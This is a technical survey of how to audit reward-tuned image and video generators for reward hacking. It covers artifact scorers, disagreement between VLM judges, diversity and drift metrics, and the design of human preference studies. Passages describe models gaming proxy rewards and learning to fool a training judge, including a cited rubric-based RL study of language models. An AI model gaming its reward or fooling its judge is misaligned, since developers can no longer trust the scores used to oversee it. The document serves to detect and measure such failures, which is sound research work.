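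Low accuracy does not prove that a scorer fails to detect artifacts. The two images in a pair appear to be separate generations, so they can also differ in colour, lighting and composition. In one published example, with the prompt "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.227 and the flawed one 0.290. HPS may not have detected the flaw, or it may have detected it but scored the image higher for other attractive features. Scoring the same image with and without an added artifact would distinguish the two explanations. In either case, a rise in HPS during an audit does not show that a generator draws well-formed objects.

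These results help explain why the gold score rose in Wang and colleagues' PickScore run even though bodies had distorted proportions. The gold score's components, HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, all scored 68% or less on the artifact pairs. They start from three different networks, so choosing evaluators with unrelated encoders would not have been enough to catch the distortion.

### How far to trust ArtifactReward

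ArtifactReward is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, prompted with a yes/no question about whether an image contains artifacts. Its score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Hong and colleagues left the network unchanged and optimized only the wording of the question, starting from one sentence about unrealistic artifacts. Each round of the procedure collects images that the model misclassifies with the current wording, generates a critique and revised wordings, and keeps those that best fit the labels. One resulting prompt covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to disregard deliberate artistic styles.

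The optimization used about 200 images, some clean and some flawed. Hong and colleagues do not say whether these images also appear in the 202 test pairs, and they describe no split between images for choosing the wording and images for testing it. If the sets overlap, the 80% is partly a training score. Rewording a question leaves much less room for memorization than retraining a network, so the figure on new images may not be far below 80%. The comparison with the other eight scorers would still be unfair, because none of those had been fitted to the test images.

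When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to the HPS reward for the 1B model, scores rose on two benchmarks that use other judges. Realism on WISE, where GPT-4o scores the images, rose from 0.452 to 0.576. The score on EvalAlign, where a vision-language model rates qualities including how faithfully an image matches reality, rose from 0.757 to 0.930. These gains give some independent support to ArtifactReward, which seems to capture something that the other judges also measure. However, ArtifactReward cannot serve as a held-out evaluator for those runs because it was part of the training reward.

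Hong and colleagues report that no reward in the original four runs meaningfully increased ArtifactReward, which was a held-out score in those runs. This shows that training did not remove structural artifacts, but not that it created them. Janus-Pro could already have had some of these faults, such as bent rackets and merged bodies, before training. The score is therefore weaker evidence than the paper's phrase for structural artifacts, "universal reward failure", might suggest.

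### One reward, two model sizes

Training on the same reward can improve one model and damage another. The table below shows scores from WISE, EvalAlign and LMM4LMM, three benchmarks that use vision-language models as judges. LMM4LMM, which Hong and colleagues spell LLM4LLM, rates perception (clarity, authenticity and aesthetics) and correspondence with the text.

| Score | 1B base | 1B, HPS | 1B, detector | 7B base | 7B, HPS | 7B, detector |
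|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISE consistency | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.291 | 0.434 | 0.416 | 0.445 |
| WISE realism | 0.355 | 0.452 | 0.410 | 0.547 | 0.475 | 0.517 |
| WISE aesthetics | 0.379 | 0.612 | 0.440 | 0.553 | 0.653 | 0.544 |
| LMM4LMM perception | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.423 | 0.439 | 0.436 | 0.442 |
| LMM4LMM correspondence | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.537 | 0.542 | 0.521 | 0.557 |
| EvalAlign faithfulness | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.783 | 0.869 | 0.854 | 0.896 |

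HPS training raised realism from 0.355 to 0.452 in the 1B model and lowered it from 0.547 to 0.475 in the 7B model. The scores may have converged because HPS training pulls both models towards the same vivid style, which looks more realistic than the small model's original output and less realistic than the large model's. Two models are too few to confirm this explanation, but their opposite results show that a reward can pass an audit on one generator and still lower realism in another.

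Whether the 7B model improved also depends on how the benchmark weights its components. WISE's overall score gives 70% of the weight to consistency, 20% to realism and 10% to aesthetics. HPS training lowered this score from 0.469 to 0.451. With equal weights, the score would have risen slightly, from 0.511 to 0.515. Both calculations use the same judge ratings and differ only in how much they assume each component matters.

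Judges can disagree even about qualities with similar names. After HPS training of the 1B model, GPT-4o's realism score rose by 0.097, while EvalAlign's faithfulness score fell by 0.007. ORM training of the 7B model also raised realism, from 0.547 to 0.580, and lowered faithfulness, from 0.869 to 0.861. These drops in faithfulness are small, and Hong and colleagues' benchmark tables give no margins of error. The EvalAlign table may also contain a copying error, because the 7B entries for the detector alone and for HPS plus the detector are identical to four decimal places, both with and without ArtifactReward.

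### Two judges, opposite verdicts

Scores still disagree when both judges are recent general-purpose models asked which of two images is better overall. Ban and colleagues compared each tuned generator with its base model on 1,000 prompts from Arena users. Gemini-3.5-flash judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. A generator got one point for winning both times and half a point for winning once. GPT-5.4 then judged the same outputs.

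In the two main sets of results, for FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram-4, the judges' scores fell on opposite sides of 50% for four of the 21 tuned models. Two of those four used Arena-T2I-Hard, a recipe that combines a preference reward with a checklist of requested content. Every Ideogram-4 run also included a text-rendering reward.

| Generator | Recipe | Preference reward | Win rate, Gemini-3.5-flash | Win rate, GPT-5.4 |
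|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideogram-4 | Arena-T2I-Hard | Arena reward model | 40.1% | 57.9% |
| Ideogram-4 | Arena-T2I-Hard | PickScore | 52.4% | 45.1% |
| FLUX.2-dev | Preference reward only | Arena reward model | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| FLUX.2-dev | Preference reward only | PickScore | 46.1% | 51.7% |

The gap is widest in the first row, where Ideogram-4 trained with the Arena reward model beat its base in 40% of comparisons according to Gemini and 58% according to GPT-5.4. A developer who had only Gemini's result would discard the model, but might release it if they had only GPT-5.4's.

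Random variation between prompts is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Ban and colleagues give 95% intervals of about ±2.5 percentage points for the FLUX.2-dev models, and the two judges' intervals do not overlap in either FLUX.2-dev row. But the intervals don't establish a reversal in every case. Gemini's interval for the Arena run and GPT-5.4's for the PickScore run both include 50%, so in each row one judge found a loss and the other found no clear difference.

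Checkpoint selection explains at most some of the gaps. Ban and colleagues evaluated five checkpoints per run and reported the one with the best Gemini score, which tends to raise the Gemini score relative to the GPT-5.4 score. This could account for part of the difference in the second and third rows of the table, but it makes the first row more surprising, because the Gemini score there was the worse of the two even though it was used to select the checkpoint.

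Neither judge favors one reward by a constant amount that an auditor could subtract. On FLUX.2-dev with only a preference reward, Gemini gave the Arena version a higher win rate than the PickScore version, while GPT-5.4 did the opposite. On Ideogram-4 with Arena-T2I-Hard, both judges' rankings reversed.

The disagreement more likely comes from asking for a single overall verdict. The judging instructions list several criteria, including agreement with the prompt, text rendering and overall quality, without setting their relative weights. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on the Arena reward model alone, Gemini's separate verdicts on prompt faithfulness fell below 50% and kept falling, while its verdicts on aesthetics stayed at or above 50%. A judge that gives more weight to faithfulness would rate such a generator lower overall. This may be why GPT-5.4 rated it at 41.7%, but confirming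 that would require GPT-5.4's own verdicts on the separate criteria.

The judges agreed much more closely on badly damaged generators. FLUX.2-dev trained on the faithfulness checklist alone had a win rate of 36.6% with Gemini and 36.7% with GPT-5.4. Ideogram-4 trained on the Arena reward model and the text-rendering reward, without a checklist, scored 26.6% and 28.5%. A large decline found by both judges is therefore easier to trust than a modest gain found by one. Human votes do not settle the four disputed cases, because the models that Ban and colleagues submitted to Arena voters were trained with their own recipe.

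### Reading a split panel

Noise is the first explanation to rule out. Passaro and colleagues train each set-up with three random seeds and call two set-ups tied on a metric if their averages differ by no more than the larger of the two standard deviations, so average drift scores of 111.2 and 113.2, with standard deviations of 4.1 and 2.8, count as a tie. Noise varies greatly between set-ups, so it would be unsafe to assume the same error margin for every run. On the text-reading task, one of their set-ups had an average drift of 219 with a standard deviation of 24, while another averaged 125 with a standard deviation below 1.

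Intervals calculated from prompts don't cover variation between training runs. Ban and colleagues trained each configuration with only one seed, so their intervals show only how much a win rate might change with a different sample of prompts. A second training run could produce a generator whose win rate falls outside the interval. For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't read much into the fall from 0.439 to 0.436 in the 7B model's perception score.

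The auditor can then exclude any evaluator that shares an encoder or training votes with the reward, or that helped choose the checkpoint, and check whether an independent measure of the quality the reward is supposed to represent has also risen. For example, training Janus-Pro 7B on HPS, which is meant to predict overall preference, raised its aesthetics score but lowered consistency, realism, correspondence and faithfulness, and barely changed perception. Improving one part of what people want from an image while worsening several others is the pattern to expect from reward hacking.

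Training the same model with the detector, which is meant to improve the objects in the picture, looks more like a trade-off. Both independent measures of agreement with the prompt rose, consistency from 0.434 to 0.445 and correspondence from 0.542 to 0.557, so the gain appears to be real. But realism fell from 0.547 to 0.517, and aesthetics fell slightly.

A real gain in the trained quality does not justify an arbitrarily large loss in other qualities. If the true reward includes image quality, a generator like the one from He and colleagues' GenEval run can follow prompts well and still meet the formal definition of hacking. Developers should decide before training how large a loss they will accept on each held-out score, because otherwise they can describe almost any damage afterwards as a trade-off.

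When the reward is a checklist, disagreement between judges can help show whether the fault lies in the training judge or the checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study of language models, uses a panel of three judges from different model families and separates two problems. In the first, the judge used in training marks criteria as met when the panel does not. In the second, strong judges using the checklist favour an answer that judges without it rate as worse overall.

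The same test could work for images. If a generator trained on a checklist loses to its base model in overall comparisons, the auditor can ask other judges to answer the checklist questions about the tuned images. If they answer no where the training judge answered yes, the generator has learned to fool that judge, and the developer should replace the judge or add others. If they also answer yes, the questions omit something that matters. This is probably at least part of the problem with FLUX.2-dev trained on the faithfulness checklist alone, because Ban and colleagues found that its images had lost fine detail, which a list of requested objects and attributes would mostly miss.

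## Measuring lost diversity and drift

The near-identical pictures from Liu and colleagues' PickScore run passed every score that rates one image at a time, so an auditor also has to measure sets of images. A diversity score is the average distance between outputs for the same prompt. Drift is how far the tuned model's outputs as a whole have moved from the base model's.

### Why maximizing an average favours repetition

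Reward tuning maximizes the average score Σ p(x)·r(x), where p(x) is the probability of producing image x for a prompt and r(x) is its score. Suppose a prompt has three possible images that score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. A generator that makes each equally often averages 0.89, while one that always makes the first averages 0.90. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, without any restraint, the optimal generator puts all its probability on the highest-scoring image. If many images tie for the top score, as they can under GenEval, the objective doesn't require collapse onto one image, but training may still cause it.

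Jena and colleagues use this result to dispute Clark and colleagues' view that the collapse of DRaFT-tuned models is a sign of deficiencies in existing rewards. If maximizing an average causes the collapse, a more accurate reward would not prevent it. Reward dropout, which Clark and colleagues tried, would not prevent it either, because randomly disabling parts of the scorer only changes which average training maximizes. The argument holds for any reward that grades images one at a time. A reward that also depends on the other images in the group can penalize repetition, so Clark and colleagues are right in the sense that the usual rewards do not account for variety.

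The KL penalty limits the concentration but does not prevent it. In the earlier example of two images whose proxy scores differ by 0.1, the chance that two samples show different images falls from 50% to 21% with a penalty coefficient of 0.05.

### Distances between images for one prompt

Most diversity scores start with an encoder that turns image i into a feature vector eᵢ. He and colleagues average the cosine distance over all pairs of different images for one prompt:

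Div = mean over i ≠ j of [1 − eᵢ·eⱼ / (|eᵢ||eⱼ|)]

Suppose three images have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Their distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which average to a diversity score of 0.2. If the similarities rise to 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96 after tuning, the score drops to 0.03. The auditor repeats the calculation for many prompts and averages the results.

Passaro and colleagues show that, over a model's whole output distribution, this score equals 1 − |m|², where m is the mean of the feature vectors after scaling each to length 1. On a small sample, this formula gives a lower score because it includes each image's zero distance to itself. For the three images above, it gives 0.133 instead of 0.2. With 64 images, the difference is less than 2%.

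LPIPS, an older measure, compares two images position by position at several layers of an image-recognition network:

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ mean over positions of |wₗ ⊙ (aₗ(x) − aₗ(x′))|²

Here aₗ is the normalized activation at layer l, ⊙ is element-wise multiplication, and the weights wₗ come from human judgements of similarity. An auditor can average LPIPS within a prompt, where a low value indicates repeated compositions, or across prompts, where a falling value indicates that pictures of different subjects have come to share a style. For example, Zhang and colleagues saw repetitive backgrounds and sunlight after tuning on an aesthetic score.

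### Comparing the outputs with the base model's

A diversity score does not show which of the base model's images have disappeared. Recall addresses this. The auditor draws a ball around each tuned image in feature space, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the tuned images, and counts the base images that lie inside at least one ball:

Recall = (base images inside any ball) / (all base images)

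If the tuned model repeats one picture, the balls shrink and recall approaches zero. Many samples are needed to capture rare kinds of image. If 5% of the base model's outputs for a prompt are of one rare kind, a set of four samples will include none of that kind 81% of the time, compared with 4% for a set of 64.

The usual measure of drift is the Fréchet distance, which compares the means μ and covariances Σ of two sets of features, p and q:

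FD = |μₚ − μ_q|² + tr[Σₚ + Σ_q − 2(Σ_q^½ Σₚ Σ_q^½)^½]

FID is this distance computed on features from Inception-v3, an image-recognition network. Developers normally use it to compare generated images with real ones. Passaro and colleagues instead compare the tuned model's images with the base model's, so the ways the base model already differed from real images don't count toward the score.

With a single feature, the formula becomes (μₚ − μ_q)² + (σₚ − σ_q)², where σ is the standard deviation. If the base model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a tuned model with mean 2 and the same standard deviation has a distance of 4. A tuned model that collapses to a single point at the base mean has a distance of 1, and so does one that keeps the base mean but doubles the standard deviation. A harmless change of style can therefore produce a larger distance than a total loss of variety.

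Jena and colleagues make the same objection to existing diversity metrics that compare distributions. They propose a spectral distance that compares only the spread of the two models' outputs and ignores any shift between them. An auditor who already computes the Fréchet distance can get some of the same information by reporting its mean and covariance terms separately.

Pooling images from many prompts can also hide lost diversity. The total covariance is the average covariance within prompts plus the covariance of the prompt averages. If a generator makes one fixed picture per prompt, the covariance within prompts falls to zero, but the covariance of the prompt averages can stay as large as before, so a pooled FID may change little. Passaro and colleagues avoid this by computing the distance for each prompt and then averaging the results.

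### Diversity in the Flow-GRPO and GARDO runs

Liu and colleagues rely on sample images as evidence that diversity collapsed in their PickScore run and that the KL penalty prevents this. For their plain GRPO runs, He and colleagues measured the pairwise cosine distance between images with the DINOv3 encoder, using four images per DrawBench prompt. On their scale, which appears to be the distance multiplied by 100, the base model scored 21.84. Training on text reading lowered the score to 18.15, and training on GenEval lowered it to 15.6, a 29% drop from the base model.

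HPSv3 had already exposed the problem in both of those runs. Diversity was more informative in a third experiment, in which He and colleagues applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. After 400 steps on GenEval, all five general scores were above the base model's, with HPSv3 up from 9.70 to 12.17, but diversity had fallen from 21.84 to 14.57. The diversity score should have favoured GARDO, because it is computed from DINOv3 features and GARDO gives extra weight to good images that lie far from their neighbours in those same features. He and colleagues describe the result as the highest diversity among the methods compared, which is true only if the base model is excluded.

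Passaro and colleagues evaluated the GenEval checkpoint that Liu and colleagues released. Its ImageReward score on DrawBench was 1.01. Liu and colleagues report 1.03 with the KL penalty and 0.44 without it, so the checkpoint was probably trained with the penalty. On GenEval prompts, ImageReward rose from the base model's 0.84 to 1.22, but diversity fell from 0.302 to 0.155. The penalty seems to have preserved image quality in this run but not diversity.

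The penalized GenEval run by He and colleagues seems to contradict this, because its diversity was 21.73, almost the same as the base model's. But that generator reached only 0.81 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for the released Flow-GRPO checkpoint, so it may have changed less.

### The distribution-based study at equal reward

Passaro and colleagues compare models at matched reward to remove this ambiguity. They start from RAM, which retrains the generator on its own finished images and weights each image by its advantage. RAM also applies a KL-type restraint to the network's predicted velocities. This restraint limits drift and loss of variety only indirectly, because a change in velocities can leave the final images as varied as before.

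Their method adds a second reward that acts on the group of images directly. They test three versions:

- The DreamSim version rewards an image for being far from the others in its group. DreamSim is a perceptual distance trained to match human judgements of similarity, and this version uses the DINO encoder.
- The Fréchet version rewards images that bring the mean and covariance of the outputs closer to the base model's. It uses three encoders: ConvNeXt-V2, SigLIP2 and a large CLIP.
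- The MMD version, named after a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, needs no separate encoder. It works on SD3.5-M's internal compressed images. An image earns reward for being far from the other tuned images and loses reward for being far from eight base-model images for the same prompt.

They trained every RAM and DFR (their method) configuration with three seeds, tested it every 10 steps, and took the first checkpoint to reach a set reward. They then generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts, using the same starting noise for every model. They measured drift with Inception-v3 and DINOv2, and diversity with DreamSim's OpenCLIP version, which is held out for all three. The table shows results at a GenEval score of about 0.95. "Drift" and the first diversity column come from GenEval prompts.

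| Model | Drift, Inception-v3 | Drift, DINOv2 | Diversity, GenEval | Diversity, DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M (base) | – | – | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO, released checkpoint | 114.3 | 1019 | 0.155 | 0.189 |
| DiffusionNFT | 144.4 | 1352 | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| DiffusionNFT, several rewards | 145.1 | 1468 | 0.102 | 0.106 |
| RAM, restraint 3 | 113.2 | 1030 | 0.184 | 0.214 |
| RAM + MMD | 111.2 | 990 | 0.200 | 0.224 |
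| RAM + Fréchet | 111.0 | 980 | 0.199 | 0.231 |
| RAM + DreamSim | 114.6 | excluded | 0.218 | 0.233 |

Every version of the method produced more varied images than RAM alone. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the DreamSim version's images were 29% more diverse than those from the only RAM setting to reach that score with all three seeds. But these gains are relative to models that had already lost much of their variety. At a score of 0.95, even the DreamSim version's images were 28% less diverse than the base model's.

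The evidence on drift is less clear. In Inception-v3 features, each of the three new versions differs so little from RAM with a restraint of 3 that Passaro and colleagues' own rule counts it as a tie. In DINOv2 features, the MMD and Fréchet versions drifted less than RAM. The DreamSim version has no usable DINOv2 result because it trains on a related encoder.

The difference between diversity and drift is clearer in the text-reading experiment. At an accuracy of 0.96, the DreamSim version and RAM with a restraint of 5 had almost equal Inception-v3 drift, at 136.1 and 136.8, but diversity was 17% higher with the DreamSim reward. The MMD and Fréchet versions drifted less, at 124.9 and 121.5. These results fit the design, because only the MMD and Fréchet rewards pull images towards the base model.

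Adding preference rewards did not restore variety. The DiffusionNFT model tuned on several rewards, including PickScore, had the highest ImageReward in the study on GenEval prompts (1.48) but among the lowest diversity. It was sampled with a guidance scale of 1.0, compared with 4.5 for the other models. The guidance scale controls how strongly the prompt steers each sampling step. Weaker guidance normally gives more varied images, so this difference is unlikely to explain the low diversity.

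Diversity can also fall very early in training. With RAM's weakest restraint, it fell from 0.302 to 0.179 in the first 30 steps on GenEval, while ImageReward rose from 0.84 to 1.12. Diversity changed only a little more by the time these runs reached a GenEval score of 0.95, which took 157 steps on average. An auditor who measured only the last few checkpoints would see stable diversity and could miss the earlier loss.

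### How the measures can mislead

The choice of encoder can greatly change the measured loss of diversity. After RAM training on text reading with a restraint of 2, diversity on the sign prompts was 50% below the base model's when measured with DreamSim's OpenCLIP version and 19% below with its DINO version. CLIP-type encoders respond to written words, so they may rate signs with the same legible text as more alike. On DrawBench, where few prompts ask for signs, the losses were much closer, at 11% and 7%.

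A model trained on a diversity score can also learn to exploit that score. In the text-reading experiment, the DreamSim version trained on DINO features and ended with a DINO diversity of 0.355 on the sign prompts, above the base model's 0.307, but its OpenCLIP diversity was 0.224, below the base model's 0.258. In the GARDO run on GenEval by He and colleagues, diversity was 24.95, above the base model's 21.84, but both the training bonus and the score use DINOv3, so the rule on related encoders excludes this result.

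The average pairwise distance has the same expected value however many images are sampled, but it is noisy for individual prompts when the sample is small. If a generator makes the same picture 90% of the time for each prompt, four samples will be identical for about two-thirds of prompts, which looks like total collapse. He et al. generate four images per prompt, which gives 6 pairs, while Passaro et al. generate 64, which gives 2,016.

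The Fréchet distance is also biased upwards in small samples. If two sets of n images come from the same model and their features have total variance V, the squared distance between their sample means is 2V/n on average, even though the true distance is zero. Errors in the covariances add to this. Passaro and colleagues note that their per-prompt distances are much larger than ordinary FID values and are useful only when compared with one another. They measured this noise when calibrating their Fréchet reward, by splitting a set of base-model images in half and comparing the halves. An auditor can do the same to see how much of the reported drift comes from sampling.

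Failed images can raise a diversity score. If garbled noise replaces the third picture in the three-image example, and its similarity to each of the others is 0.2, the score rises from 0.2 to 0.57, although the user gets fewer usable pictures. He and colleagues designed GARDO's diversity bonus with this risk in mind, so it multiplies the advantage only of images that score above the group average. For the same reason, an auditor should report diversity with a quality score, or calculate it after removing failed images. Recall has a similar weakness, because one strange image far from the rest can have a very large ball that covers many base images.

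Measuring drift does not show whether a change is damage or intended. If a developer tunes a photorealistic generator to paint in watercolour, successful tuning will increase its distance from the base model. He et al. give a simpler example with artificial data, in which the base model rarely samples one of several high-reward clusters. GARDO finds that cluster, which improves both reward and variety but also moves the distribution away from the base model's. Drift is therefore better as a reason to inspect the images than as evidence of hacking.

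### When lost diversity is evidence of hacking

Loss of diversity counts as reward hacking only if the generator is supposed to provide variety. Variety matters to someone who asks for four alternatives and much less to someone who needs one correct diagram. If the true reward in the formal definition grades each image separately, a generator that repeats one excellent picture still scores well on it. The developer should decide before training whether the true reward includes variety.

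Diversity comparisons with the base model should also use the same random seeds and number of images, and they must allow for mistakes that tuning has corrected. SD3.5-M scores only 0.63 on GenEval, so some of the variety in its output comes from wrong counts, colours and positions. If the tuned model always draws the four giraffes requested, the variety that came from wrong counts should disappear. An auditor can control for this by comparing diversity only among images that satisfy the prompt.

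Measuring diversity on prompts unrelated to the training task provides a second check. In Passaro and colleagues' text-reading experiment, RAM with a restraint of 5 lost 26% of its diversity on sign prompts but only 8% on DrawBench. Much of the loss on sign prompts could come from the signs now carrying the correct words. The released Flow-GRPO checkpoint lost 31% of its diversity on DrawBench when measured with OpenCLIP and 26% with DINO, and better accuracy on GenEval's narrow templates is much less likely to explain those losses.

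Neither He and colleagues nor Passaro and colleagues set a threshold for an unacceptable loss, but the variation between training seeds gives a lower limit for one. In Passaro and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation of diversity on the task prompts was between about 2% and 13% of its average, so a loss below 10% in a single run is weak evidence. A loss of 25% or more is much harder to attribute to chance if it appears with two unrelated encoders, also occurs on unrelated prompts, and remains after the auditor removes incorrect images. The Flow-GRPO checkpoint meets the first two conditions. The published averages don't show whether it meets the third, because they include the base model's incorrect images.

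## Designing a human preference study for a reward-tuned model

Automatic scores for quality, diversity and drift only approximate human judgement, and they can fail to flag a generator that draws visibly distorted bodies, as the gold score did in the GRPO-Guard experiments. A preference study measures human judgement directly. Raters see two outputs for the same prompt, one from the tuned model and one from the base model, and choose the better one. The tuned model's preference rate is the share of comparisons it wins. If the proxy score has risen but the preference rate is clearly below 50%, the auditor has the most direct evidence of reward hacking available, provided that the pairs are a fair sample and there are enough votes.

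### Drawing the pairs

The auditor first decides which checkpoint to test. Before a release, the auditor tests the checkpoint that users will get. To compare two training methods, the auditor chooses checkpoints with matching rewards, as Passaro and colleagues do when comparing automatic scores.

The prompts should be a random sample of what users ask for, including some unlike the training prompts. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024), an early large study at Pinterest, tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward. Its human test used 300 prompts drawn at random from DiffusionDB, a collection of real users' prompts, and 100 from PartiPrompts, a benchmark not used in training. The original and tuned models generated images from the same random seed. A shared seed often gives the two images a similar layout, which makes it easier to see what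 tuning has changed. The auditor should also fix the seeds in advance and keep whatever images they produce.

Failed outputs belong in the sample too. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that write code for short animations. In one of its human tests, 536 of 2,672 responses produced no video. If tuning changes how often a model fails this way, comparing only finished videos misses part of the effect. An auditor can count a missing output as a loss or report the failure rates separately.

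Sampler settings should normally match, as in an automatic audit, but the guidance scale is harder to choose. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, switch guidance off in both training and evaluation. This treats the tuned models in their comparison equally. But base models usually need guidance to follow the prompt, so a base model without it might lose even to a hacked generator. The auditor should run the base model at the settings its users choose. A second comparison at identical settings would show how much of the result comes from sampling.

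The software hides the model names and randomizes the left-right order for each pair. Suppose raters pick the left image 55% of the time regardless of its content. If the tuned model's image always appears on the left, raters will seem to prefer it 55% of the time even if tuning changed nothing. Hiding the names works less well when one model has a recognizable style, because a rater who has seen thirty oversaturated pictures can guess that they share a source. Adding pairs from other models makes guessing harder, and raters from outside the project have less reason to favour a particular model.

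### Questions, ties and control pairs

A single question about overall preference can hide a trade-off between image quality and how well the image matches the prompt. The Pinterest raters answered separate questions about which image had higher fidelity and quality, which matched the prompt better, and which they preferred overall. Each question had a neutral option and an option to report that an image had failed to load.

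The instructions given to raters also affect which image they prefer overall. Zhang and colleagues at Pinterest told raters that fidelity and beauty usually matter more than agreement with the prompt. The exception was an image that matched the prompt clearly better, had only slightly lower visual fidelity and had no disturbing artifacts. A generator tuned on GenEval that draws the right objects against a ruined background would probably do worse under these instructions than under ones that put the prompt first.

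The study should ask about visible faults in a separate question, preferably for each image individually. A rater may say that image A has fewer faults than image B even when both have a deformed hand. With a yes/no question, such as whether the image contains a malformed body part or object, the auditor can calculate a fault rate for each model.

Yes/no answers also let the auditor measure how well raters agree, though raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most answers are the same. In the animation study, two annotators judged whether each of 2,136 videos showed the motion described. They agreed on 87% and settled the rest by discussion. The best of four VLM judges matched their final labels 87.8% of the time. But the strongest language model on this benchmark passed only 21.5% of the time, so most videos were failures, and a judge that rejected every video would probably have matched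 around three-quarters of the labels. Reporting agreement separately for passes and failures avoids this problem.

Wang and colleagues also trained a 7B language model with a VLM judge's answers as the reward. Its pass rate rose from 0% to 11.1%, and they report no evidence of reward hacking. Human labels on the tuned model's videos are the most relevant evidence for such a claim, ideally from several stages of training, because the judge may become less accurate as the outputs change.

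Raters should be able to declare a tie, since a forced guess pulls the preference rate towards 50%. The auditor then has to state how ties count. In *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) held blind votes on video generators and allowed ties. In one vote, their method, DDRL, beat the base model 32% of the time, tied 52% and lost 16%. Its preference rate is 67% if ties are excluded and 58% if each tie counts as half a win. The paper usually reports the difference between wins and losses, which is 16 points here. Its explanation of this measure mistakenly gives 32 points for 40% wins and 18% losses, when the difference is 22.

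The auditor also mixes in control pairs whose results are predictable. If both images come from the base model with different seeds, and the software randomly labels one of them "tuned", that label should win about half the time. A win rate clearly different from half points to an error in the randomization or scoring. Showing a pair again with the sides reversed measures a rater's consistency. Adding a fault, such as a sixth finger, to one image in a pair tests whether raters notice such faults, which even careful people can miss. The auditor should set the rules for excluding unreliable raters before seeing which model they favoured.

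### How many votes a study needs

The sample size depends on how small a preference the study has to detect. Let p be the true share of decisive votes, meaning votes other than ties, that favour one model. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the preference, the number of independent votes is approximately

n = [1.96 · √0.25 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)².

With p = 0.55, the numerator is about 1.96 and the denominator is 0.0025, so the study needs about 780 votes. The number of votes needed falls quickly as p increases.

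| True preference | Independent decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |
| 80% | about 20 |

A study needs the same number of votes whichever model people prefer, so detecting a 70% preference for either the tuned model or the base model takes 47 votes. With 100 votes, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if it is at least 64%. A small panel can therefore detect severe reward hacking but will usually miss mild damage. If half of all votes are ties, collecting 780 decisive votes takes roughly 1,570 votes in total.

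Failing to find a difference does not show that the models are equally good. If 50 votes split 25 to 25, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. A developer who wants to show that tuning did no serious harm should choose the lowest acceptable vote share for the tuned model in advance, such as 45%, and check that the whole interval lies above it. If the two models are equal, the study again needs about 780 votes for an 80% chance of passing that check.

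### Repeated raters and repeated prompts

Votes are not independent when the same people judge many pairs or several people judge the same pair. One rater may like vivid colour throughout the study, and one prompt may suit the tuned model whoever looks at it. If R raters judge pairs from P prompts and cast N votes in total, spread evenly, the variance of the preference rate is approximately

σ²_rater/R + σ²_prompt/P + σ²_rest/N.

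Collecting more votes from the same raters on the same prompts doesn't reduce the error caused by differences between raters or between prompts. Near a 50% preference rate, a single vote has a variance of 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of this variance comes from differences between raters, 30% from differences between prompts and 65% from everything else. If eight raters each judge the same 30 pairs, one per prompt, they cast 240 votes, and the 95% confidence interval for the preference rate is about ±13.5 percentage points. If 80 raters cast 240 votes, each on a different prompt, the interval shrinks to about ±6.6 points. Under the same assumptions, matching the precision of 780 independent votes would take about 1,200 votes from 100 raters, with every vote on a different prompt.

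New prompts usually add more information than extra votes on an existing pair, although some pairs need several raters so that the auditor can measure agreement. To calculate an interval from real votes, the auditor can use a bootstrap, which draws raters and prompts at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the preference rate from their votes. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only eight raters, even this interval tends to be too narrow.

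At Pinterest, five raters judged each pair of outputs from 400 prompts and preferred the tuned model to the base model 80.3% of the time. Even if the five always agreed, leaving only 400 independent votes, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±4 points, so chance cannot explain a preference of that size.

### Where votes contradicted the reward

Human votes can reverse the ranking given by the training score. The Pinterest researchers tuned the same base model on ImageReward with several methods. On DiffusionDB prompts, ReFL had the highest score, 1.290, compared with 0.845 for their own method. But human raters ranked their method first of five and ReFL fourth. ReFL's images had excessive detail and high-frequency noise. A method that reweights the base model's images by their reward scored 0.438 but came second in the human ranking.

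Ye and colleagues, at Stanford and NVIDIA, found a sharper conflict between reward and human preference in video. They tuned Cosmos2.5, a video generator meant to produce physically plausible scenes, on VideoAlign, which averages scores for visual quality, motion quality and agreement with the text. They ran DanceGRPO once and Flow-GRPO twice, with a different strength of KL penalty each time. After 256 iterations, all three tuned models earned higher rewards than the base model, but people preferred the base model's videos in every comparison. The tuned models won between 4% and 8% of the votes, while the base model won between 32% and 84%.

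These losses bear on the dispute over the KL penalty because both Flow-GRPO runs used one. When Ye and colleagues raised the coefficient to 0.1, the measured divergence levelled off, but later checkpoints still produced noisy textures. They suggest that the penalty becomes unreliable because it compares the tuned and base models on the tuned model's own intermediate samples, which may be unlike the base model's training data. DDRL instead adds the ordinary diffusion training loss on real or previously generated data. Liu and colleagues' evidence that the penalty preserves image quality may therefore not extend to video rewards.

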